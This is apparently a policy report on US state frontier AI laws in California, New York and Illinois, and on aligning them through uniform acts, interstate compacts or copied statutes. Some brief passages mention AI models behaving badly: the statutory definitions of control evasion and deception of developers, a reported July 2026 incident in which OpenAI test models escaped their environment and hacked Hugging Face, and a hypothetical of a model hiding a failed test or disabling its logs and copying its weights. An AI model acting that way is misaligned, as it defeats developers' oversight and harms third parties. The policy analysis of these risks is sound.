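# Uniform Acts, Interstate Compacts and Model Bills as Ways to Align US State AI Law

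## The three state frontier AI laws and the three ways to align them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI transparency law, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to government. California went first, in September 2025, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a frontier AI transparency law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills pending in Congress in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported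 that a Senate draft from the same month would override state AI laws.

For now, states are making these rules, and more states may join them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. Each new state can follow the existing text or write its own. States have faced this choice for more than a century in fields such as commercial law, insurance and professional licensing. They have three main ways to align their laws without waiting for Congress: adopting a uniform act, joining an interstate compact, or copying another state's statute.

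### What the three laws share

The three laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Long stretches of them match word for word, and the overlap is deliberate. New York's final version replaced much of the original RAISE text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts, and Illinois then built on both.

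All three laws cover a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) puts this group at only a few companies today, though the number could grow quickly by 2030. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among those that the Illinois law covers.

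The laws are about very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
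- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

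The main duty of a large frontier developer is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when that happens, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's outputs) from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models it runs only internally. The states let each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but a developer that fails to follow its framework violates the law. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as one in which companies design the practices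 and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and government bodies get the means to check that evidence.

Any frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies that already publish a "system card" or "model card" (the technical document that often accompanies a model's release) can put all of this there. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why,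 and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Other information goes to the state and stays confidential. Large frontier developers send in summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
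- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

On a plain reading, this leaves out a good deal. Suppose a model breaks into another company's database, injures nobody and causes a few million dollars of damage. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way just described. Such a case is plausible. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases.

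The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can sue for civil penalties when these core duties are violated, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to provide a basic transparency report and any incident reports, but the penalty sections do not name it.

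| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
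| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

New York has two signing dates because of a local custom called the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later enacts agreed changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives both dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the Illinois act's general start date. From that day, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state that names its principal owners and contacts. The duties to publish a framework and to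 hire an independent auditor each year (which neither California nor New York requires) start on January 1, 2028. The statute sets no separate start date for incident reporting, so that duty should also begin in January 2027.

In early December 2026, then, only California's law is in force. Nobody has yet seen the three agencies handle the same incident.

### What "consistent" can mean

AI developers generally train one model to sell everywhere and publish one set of safety documents for it. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a company cannot avoid it just by having no office there. Every state that passes such a law therefore regulates the same few companies and models. If the laws conflict, a company cannot resolve the conflict by treating customers differently in each state, unless it withdraws from one. Governments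 also benefit from consistent laws, because safety disclosures and incident reports are easier to compare when they use the same definitions.

Lawyers who read the Illinois law in the summer of 2026 described its effect in nearly opposite terms. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, said it added to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine saw a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three laws "essentially a national framework". Both descriptions are defensible because laws can be consistent in at least three ways.

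**Identical text** means that states enact the same words. The three definitions of catastrophic risk come very close to this. One benefit is that when a court or agency in one state settles what a phrase means, lawyers in the other states have an interpretation to rely on. But identical words can still produce different results, because applying them can require judgment. For example, officials in California and New York could disagree about whether a model's deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

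**Compatible duties** means that a company can satisfy every state with one course of conduct, even where the texts differ. For example, a developer that learns of facts that make a critical safety incident likely has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days from discovery to tell California. If it tells all three states within the 72 hours, it meets every deadline. Duties become incompatible only when one state forbids what another requires, and the drafters took some care to avoid that. All three laws let a developer redact a published document where another state's law requires it. Each also lets the state's agency designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent, after which a developer can meet the state duty by following the federal rule (Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires outside audits). The drawback of compatible duties is that the strictest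 state sets the standard for everybody. A developer that operates in Illinois will have to pay for a yearly audit from 2028, and people in the other 49 states will be able to read the published findings whether or not their legislatures voted for an audit.

**A shared regulator** means one body that receives the reports and decides what the rules require. The current laws don't create one. A developer has to report the same event to an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York, and both an emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Each could reach its own view of whether the event counted as an incident. Each also has to find staff who understand frontier models, and New York and Illinois will bill large developers for the cost of administering the law. A joint body would need one team and could give one answer, but each state would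 have to give up some control.

States can achieve one of the three goals without achieving the others. They could enact identical text and enforce it in conflicting ways, or keep quite different laws that a careful company can obey all at once. A proposal to "align" state AI law is hard to judge until its supporters specify which goal they want.

### The three routes

A **uniform act** is a text that the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) writes and asks every state to enact with as few changes as possible. The ULC consists of more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors appointed by the states. Its best-known product is the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of American sales and banking law, which it wrote with the American Law Institute. A uniform act becomes law in a state only if the legislature passes it as an ordinary statute. The legislature can change the wording before passing it,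 which lawyers call a nonuniform amendment, and a later legislature can amend or repeal the act without asking the ULC or any other state. Where similar aims matter more than identical wording, the ULC offers a looser "model act" instead.

An **interstate compact** is a contract between states. Officials or experts from the interested states usually negotiate the text, sometimes with help from an outside organization. Because it is a contract, each state that joins must enact it in substantially the same terms. A compact binds its members, so a state cannot change its own copy alone. It must persuade the others to change the terms or withdraw in the way the compact allows. Of the three routes, only a compact can itself create a shared regulator. Many compacts set up a commission on which each member state has a seat, and some give that commission power to adopt rules. The Constitution requires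 Congress to approve some compacts, and that approval gives a compact the force of federal law. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, for example, which runs airports, bridges and tunnels on both sides of the Hudson, was created by a 1921 compact.

**Copying a template statute** is the simplest route, and the one the states have used so far for frontier AI. One legislature writes a law for its own state, and others enact the same text with whatever changes they like. They need no commission and no agreement with the first state. No state is bound afterwards, so the first can amend its law and leave the others with the old version. A model bill is similar, but it is a draft that any group, public or private, writes for legislators in several states to introduce. Unlike a template statute, which has already passed one legislature and one governor's review, a model bill may never have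 been law anywhere.

Copying another state's law has prominent backers in office. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The argument for a uniform act is that a standing body of legal experts would draft it, and the argument for a compact is that it would create binding commitments and perhaps a joint agency.

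Two other camps reject all three routes. One thinks the job belongs to Congress. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The other camp is content for state laws to differ, since variation lets each legislature answer to its own voters and try its own rules. They tend to doubt that the differences do much damage, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) has disputed the claim that state AI bills form a patchwork nobody could comply with.

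## The case for copying one state's statute

People who favor copying think a few large states can set a national standard by passing the same law. California, New York and Illinois hold about a fifth of the US population, and an AI developer that wants customers there has to obey all three states' laws. If the laws match, the developer can follow one set of rules everywhere.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Shortly before the Illinois legislature voted, he told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*) that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He modeled the plan on the tech industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which spread while Congress failed to pass a federal one.

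### How copying spreads a law

The first state does most of the drafting work. California needed two attempts, according to CSIS. Governor Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. The report came out in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. In between, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators and then removed it. A second legislature can start from the finished text, substitute its own agencies, and spend its time on the few points it wants to change.

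Each state that copies the statute also gives companies more reason to want the next state to copy it. Suppose a developer has published a framework for California, worked out how to write transparency reports, and assigned someone to report incidents. New York requires the same ten topics in the framework and the same items in the report, so the developer only has to add a second set of filings and a faster incident process. The developer has much more reason to fight a bill that defines "frontier model" differently, because its lawyers would have to work out again which models are covered and which duties apply. Its lobbyists will therefore tend to steer legislators toward the existing text. Legislators can also answer the complaint that the rules are unworkable by pointing to companies that already follow them.

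In February 2026, before Illinois acted, three executives at Trustible, an AI governance company, predicted this outcome in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. They expected many states to adopt the California and New York frameworks wholesale.

Copying a statute depends on people working across states. CSIS found that key state lawmakers had coordinated their bills, and that largely the same companies and advocacy groups had taken part in state after state.

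### How New York came to adopt California's text

New York's legislature did not set out to copy anybody. It passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, more than three months before SB 53 became law. The sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, and their bill differed from California's eventual law in several ways:

- It selected companies by how much they spent on computing, where SB 53 uses revenue. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some cheaper models "distilled" from larger ones (trained to imitate them).
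- It would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models.
- It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where SB 53 gives them 15 days.
- It set the bar for a catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries, where SB 53 uses more than 50, and left out the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

New York's bill was stricter than California's law on every point except the last, where California's was broader. The test for coverage mattered because some AI companies raise billions in venture capital while earning little revenue, as City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explained. A spending test would have covered them, along with Chinese developers that tend to have lower revenues.

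Governor Kathy Hochul then used the year-end deadline as leverage. The bill reached her only in December (Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*), and it would have died if she had taken no action by the end of the year (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Legislators who rejected her terms therefore risked getting no law at all.

The governor's opening offer was to replace the RAISE text with SB 53, almost word for word. In her approval message, she complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". City & State New York reported that the two sides seemed stuck for a while, with the governor treating her proposal as a best offer and legislators refusing so large a retreat. They eventually took California's text as the base and bargained over additions. The sponsors regained the 72-hour deadline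 and won firmer wording on what a framework must contain and a new office with broader authority than California's, but they lost the spending test and the ban on releasing unsafe models and accepted lower fines.

Hochul signed the original bill a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. She said the deal built on California's framework to create a "unified benchmark" among the leading tech states (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

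The chapter amendment with the agreed changes appeared on January 6, 2026, and passed its second chamber on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it later that month. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article created by the 2025 bill and replaces it with a new one. Even the opening findings follow California's, including the observation that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but not all of them disclose enough. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, called this a remarkably rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", meaning the spread of California's rules to other states.

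The bargaining shows in small differences of wording. Here are three clauses from the two laws:

| Clause | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework does | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten topics |
| When the deadline for reporting an incident starts | "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has |
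| How often to send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule "specified by" the developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule "requested by" the developer and "agreed upon by the office" |

New York's framework clause leaves a company less room to describe its approach in generalities, though nobody yet knows how much detail the new office will demand. The difference in the incident clause matters more. A California developer can investigate until it is sure an incident happened, and its 15 days arguably begin only then, whereas New York's reporting period can begin with a well-founded suspicion. The third difference is that a company can set its own reasonable schedule in California but needs the regulator's consent in New York.

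A developer that meets New York's version of each clause should also meet California's. That is why Morrison Foerster could advise in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the amendment might make multistate compliance easier even though the texts still differ.

Copying a statute can introduce drafting errors. California puts the duty to submit internal-use summaries in its transparency section. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but the clause that shields the summaries from public-records requests still refers to the transparency section. The drafters most likely carried over California's arrangement and missed a cross-reference. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, but a company's lawyers would prefer not to need a ruling.

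### How Illinois joined

Illinois legislators had several texts to choose from in 2026. Under Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February, developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits of frontier developers with child-protection plans for large chatbot companies. A third bill, SB 3312, had the same title as the eventual law, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, and used California-style definitions. It also proposed a consortium and would have had a state department review the definitions and recommend updates.

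The Illinois legislature chose SB 315, which added an annual audit to the California and New York text. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 22, 2026, as reported in *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and sent SB 3312 back to committee the same day. The House had passed SB 315 by May 29, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The Illinois drafters clearly worked from both earlier laws, choosing between them clause by clause. They took the framework clause from California, so Illinois did not adopt the stronger wording ("in detail", "handles") that Gounardes and Bores had won in New York. They took the incident deadline from New York, which is 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The clause on internal-use summaries combines the two laws by letting the developer specify the schedule, as in California, but requiring the agency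 to agree to it, as in New York.

The bill had unusually wide support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) presented it as modeled on California's and New York's laws. OpenAI endorsed it about a week before Politico's interview with Lehane. This surprised Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had fought the company over the California law and accused it of weakening New York's. He told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits, to match the other two, and called the endorsement "a deliberate reset".

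OpenAI had also changed its mind about how states should avoid conflicting rules. By 2026 Lehane wanted the states to supply the template, but in an earlier letter to California, which PYMNTS reported, he had asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have aligned California's law with outside standards and made a state template less important.

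### Which other states are following

No fourth state has enacted a copy of the statute. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report the American Enterprise Institute published in late October 2026, lists only California, New York and Illinois as having passed such laws.

Massachusetts is the closest, with a bill, S.2630, that nearly copies SB 53. CSIS found that it had the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same 15-day deadline for reporting ordinary incidents, and no mandatory outside evaluation. The state Senate has since gone much further, passing an economic development bill on July 24, 2026 with a section that requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House had passed its own version on July 8 by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state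 to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30 and had not reached one by early December. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and any bill not finished by then will die.

**Michigan**'s HB 4668 was not close to final approval in June 2026, according to CSIS. The bill resembles the existing state laws but does not match them. It covers companies based on their computing costs, as the original RAISE Act did, requires third-party audits, and lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Passing it unchanged would make the state laws less alike.

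In February 2026, Utah was considering a bill inspired by the California and New York laws, according to the Trustible executives. The bill had not become law when AEI published its October report.

A map in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* shows New Jersey as having passed an AI safety law. The map is almost certainly wrong, or else includes some other kind of law. MultiState's accompanying article describes Illinois as the third state to act, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine also counts Illinois as third, and AEI leaves New Jersey out.

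The template has spread from one state to three, and the most advanced bill in a fourth state contains a major addition. This shows that a legislature can copy a frontier AI law when its leaders want to, but three states are a small sample, and all three have Democratic governors. Politico doubted that OpenAI could go much further without Republicans, and Lehane himself suggested that AI safety laws in Republican states might put more weight on protecting children. The lopsided vote in Illinois is some evidence that Republican legislators can support the frontier text, although voting for a bill there is easier than leading the effort to pass one in a state that Republicans govern.

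### Where the supporters disagree

OpenAI, the governors and the safety advocates all back copying, but they want different things from it.

Lehane would rather have a federal law, but in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, he argued that states can help bring one about step by step if their laws mirror one another, because Congress will find it easier to adopt a standard that big states already share. He wanted states to keep aligning on three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that going beyond these risks "policy creep", which would leave regulators with laws that are hard to enforce and divert developers' resources from safety, especially at start-ups. He also wanted states to leave national security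 risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

Differing definitions would take up developers' time, and federal experts have access to classified information that a state agency lacks. But the argument about start-ups is weak for this kind of law, because its computing and revenue thresholds exempt them from most or all of the duties. It would be a better argument against differing state laws on subjects such as chatbots or hiring software.

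Governors have a further motive to add to the laws they copy. Copying gives them rules that companies already know how to follow, but adding something also lets them claim leadership. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he described his state as a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Hochul likewise said New York was setting the national standard, although most of her text came from California. Lehane acknowledged that bills often pick up extra provisions to secure the votes they need.

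Those extra provisions are a large part of copying's appeal to safety advocates. Copying gets the basic duties into law quickly, and each legislature can then try to add a stronger one. Bores said the New York deal had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had been claiming. When Lehane listed the core elements in July 2026, he included independent audits, which Illinois had become the first state to require only nine days earlier. An advocate could reasonably conclude that OpenAI expands its list of core elements when a state adds a new requirement.

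AI companies are openly disputing this in Massachusetts, where the Senate's plan would require outside evaluations every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big tech companies over the plan. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, says Anthropic supports it because it thinks AI companies shouldn't assess their own safety. According to the same summary, OpenAI wants states to match Illinois's yearly audit and says more frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help people defend themselves. The summary also says Massachusetts could not use the results to stop a company developing AI. Any delay would therefore have to come from the work of the reviews, so OpenAI's argument depends on how burdensome they would be.

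The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, while the Massachusetts evaluator would test how dangerous the company's models are. A company could do well on one review and badly on the other. Matching Illinois would therefore mean giving up that testing, not only changing how often reviews happen.

OpenAI's position has continued to change. In July 2026, two models it was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to disclose this, but the company did. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, including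 the gap, so amending California's law would not fix the other two.

By September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was urging states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted and saying that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He endorsed four more California bills, including one to create a system for designating independent AI assessors and another to regulate AI auditors. He also backed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation, without explicitly endorsing an evaluation every four months.

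The disagreement is therefore narrower than it was in the spring. OpenAI now accepts that the shared standard should rise but wants states to move together, while advocates are happy for one state to go first and the others to catch up. Some doubt that OpenAI is committed to state law at all. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that the company's president helps fund a political action committee that wants to preempt state law.

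### If nothing binds the states, why would the laws stay aligned?

One objection to copying is that no state promises to keep the text it copied. Supporters can reply that developers cannot afford to give up a large state's market, so the country gets one standard in practice even without a contract among states.

The first step in that reply is convincing for these three states. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, and it is hard to imagine a leading developer giving up New York's banks and law firms to avoid publishing a safety framework. That step is less convincing for a small state with a demanding law, where a company might withhold its newest model, or threaten to, and the legislature might back down.

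The reply also depends on the states' duties staying compatible, as they have so far. If one large state forbade what another required, the size of their markets would make the conflict worse, because the company couldn't afford to leave either.

Even where both assumptions hold, market size explains why companies obey state laws, but not why legislatures would keep those laws the same, which is why Lehane has to ask states for "discipline". Massachusetts has about seven million people, roughly 2% of the US population. If its Senate gets its way, a developer would commission an evaluation every four months of the model it sells everywhere, because it cannot test a model for catastrophic risk only for customers there. The pressure that made California's text a national standard would also spread an addition from a much smaller state. Advocates may welcome that, but it is a problem for anyone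 who wants to keep the standard to a fixed core.

Later states also gain less from passing the statute than the first state did, because much of what it produces is public. Someone in Ohio can already read the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish to comply with California's law. By passing an exact copy, Ohio would get its own incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks, and its attorney general could sue. Those gains matter, especially if Ohio doubts that California will enforce its law. But the legislatures most willing to make the effort may be the ones that want something California's law lacks, and they are the most likely to change the text.

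## The case for a uniform act from the Uniform Law Commission

A legislature that copies California's SB 53 gets the text but little help interpreting or maintaining it. California's legislative committees published analyses of the bill, but a judge in Illinois has no duty to read them or to consider how a judge in New York interpreted the same phrase. If the text needs fixing, no one is responsible for telling every state that copied it. The ULC tries to solve these problems for its own acts by publishing an explanation with the text, instructing courts to interpret it consistently across states, and maintaining the act after states pass it. But a uniform act takes years to produce, and the ULC had not begun one on frontier AI by its July 2026 meeting.

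### How the ULC writes an act

Anyone can propose a uniform act. *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (Dahlberg and Morris, 2015), a guide from Colorado's legislative staff, lists bar associations, state agencies, private interest groups and individuals among past proposers. The ULC's Committee on Scope and Program screens proposals and recommends the promising ones to the Executive Committee, which can appoint a **study committee**.

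A study committee surveys existing law, sounds out likely supporters and opponents, and reports on whether an act is worth writing, but does not draft one itself. The Uniform Law Commission's *New Project Criteria*, the current guidance for the screeners, suggests starting perhaps 12 to 15 studies a year and sending only the best five or six on to drafting.

If the Executive Committee approves, a **drafting committee** takes over. It has a chair, several commissioners from different states and a "reporter" who prepares the drafts, usually a law professor who knows the field. According to the Uniform Law Commission (ULC)'s *Drafting Committees*, the American Bar Association (ABA) assigns at least one adviser, and interested groups can send observers, who may speak at the meetings. For a frontier AI act, the observers would probably include AI companies, safety groups and the state agencies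 that receive incident reports. The meetings are open to the public, and the ULC posts every draft online.

The full Uniform Law Commission meets for about a week each July and reviews drafts line by line. An act must go through this review at two or more annual meetings before the states vote on it, with one vote per delegation. Approval requires a majority of the states present and at least twenty states. The commission usually also asks the American Bar Association's House of Delegates to endorse the approved act.

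The ULC "can only propose" acts, as its *About Us* page puts it, so its commissioners try to get their own state legislatures to pass them. They have a duty to seek a hearing for an act unless they think it unsuitable for their state, according to *The ULC Project Selection Process* (Hecht, 2020), a memo by the general counsel of the Multistate Tax Commission, which drafts model tax rules for states. But commissioners are unpaid volunteers, and some do very little. In its 2021–22 annual report, the ULC complained that too many new commissioners drifted away or were replaced by their states before they had engaged deeply.

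Pennsylvania's pending bills illustrate the work of getting uniform acts passed. Stradley Ronon, the law firm where ULC president Lisa Jacobs practices in the state, described them in *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). One bill on inherited land and the transfer of real estate at death had good prospects once legislators fixed a tax problem. A consumer debt act would probably need nonuniform changes to satisfy a legal aid group. The police union and some district attorneys opposed an act requiring police to record interrogations, and the firm thought it unlikely to pass soon.

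ULC documents differ slightly on how long the drafting process takes. Under the current criteria, a study should take a year or less, and drafting committees normally work for at least two years. Dahlberg and Morris put the whole process at four years or more. The Uniform Assignment for Benefit of Creditors Act, which covers an alternative to bankruptcy for failing businesses, was drafted fairly quickly. The drafting committee first met in the fall of 2023, according to White and Williams' *Uniform Law Commission Approves Uniform Assignment for Benefit of Creditors Act*. The ULC approved the act in July 2025, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025), and the ABA endorsed it the following February.

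A project on deed fraud, in which someone records a fake transfer of another person's house, has moved even faster. The Uniform Law Commission's *All Committees* still listed it at the study stage in December 2025. It had a drafting committee by February 2026 and a first floor debate that July.

At that speed, a one-year frontier AI study starting in early 2027 could lead to readings in July 2028 and July 2029, and the first states could pass the act in 2030. Under Dahlberg and Morris's four-year minimum, approval would not come until 2031. The ULC can skip the study stage if it thinks a topic is ready, which would save about a year. By comparison, Illinois enacted its version of California's text a little over nine months after California enacted the original.

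### What a uniform act adds to a copied statute

The ULC publishes **official comments** with its acts, usually after each section, explaining what the drafters meant. Comments don't bind a court, but judges often rely on them, especially in commercial law. They could clarify some of the vaguer phrases in the frontier AI laws, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", the threshold for reporting a model's deception. A comment could explain that a coding model concealing a failed test would not ordinarily meet that threshold, but a model that disables its own activity logs and then tries to copy its weights would. Officials in California and New York would then start from the same examples.

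Uniform acts also normally include **a clause on uniform interpretation**, which directs courts to consider the need to keep the law the same among the states that have enacted it. A New York judge may follow a California decision without such a clause if the reasoning seems good, but the clause makes agreement between the states a reason in itself. Some states also give their uniform law commissioners the job of promoting uniform interpretation. A bill text from the Iowa Legislature, for example, charges the state's commission with bringing about uniform judicial interpretation "as far as practicable".

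The interpretation clause would do less in a frontier AI act than in most uniform acts, because attorneys general will have only a few companies to sue and judges will probably see few cases. Most questions will come up when company lawyers or agency staff decide whether an event counts as an incident. The clause would therefore need to cover agencies as well as courts.

The third addition is **maintenance**. Some important uniform acts have standing editorial boards that keep them relevant and working as intended, according to Probate & Property (2022), an ABA magazine. The board for the Uniform Commercial Code can issue commentaries when courts disagree about a provision, without waiting for legislatures to amend it. A similar board for frontier AI could have published guidance after the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report.

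Having an institution in charge doesn't guarantee prompt updates, though. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is in force in 52 jurisdictions, but the ULC last amended it in 1985. It didn't appoint a committee to update the act until July 2025, after 40 years of change in law and technology (Uniform Law Commission, *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees*, 2025).

The definition of a trade secret also matters, because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. California and Illinois have enacted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, but New York has not and still relies on its courts' older definition. Developers could therefore be allowed to redact slightly different information in New York. A uniform frontier AI act could remove this difference by including its own definition.

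### Why merchants and banks wanted the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is the best evidence for the ULC's method, because every state has enacted all or most of it. It covers sales of goods, checks and other payments, and loans secured by property such as inventory or machinery. The ULC drafted it with the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. In the 1940s, the Falk Foundation gave money for the drafting.

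Businesses wanted the Uniform Commercial Code because their transactions often crossed state lines. Suppose a factory in Ohio sells pumps on credit to a dealer in Indiana, who pays with a check drawn on a bank in Illinois. If the pumps are defective, the factory and the dealer need to know which state's law decides whether the dealer can reject them. If somebody forged a signature on the check, the banks need to know which of them bears the loss. A bank clerk handling thousands of checks cannot look up a separate rule for each state.

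Before the code, lenders had a worse problem. To get a claim on a borrower's equipment, they had to choose among legal devices such as chattel mortgages, conditional sales and trust receipts. Each had its own formalities, which varied by state, and a lender that got them wrong could lose its collateral to another creditor. The code replaced these devices with a single kind of "security interest" and a standard way to give public notice of it.

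In many of these disputes, businesses cared more about having a settled rule than about which rule it was. The same bank may lose under the forged-check rule in one case and gain in another, and most merchants both buy and sell. Businesses could also contract around many of the rules they disliked. These conditions made it much easier for interest groups to accept a common text, and the businesses that benefited were in every state and could lobby every legislature.

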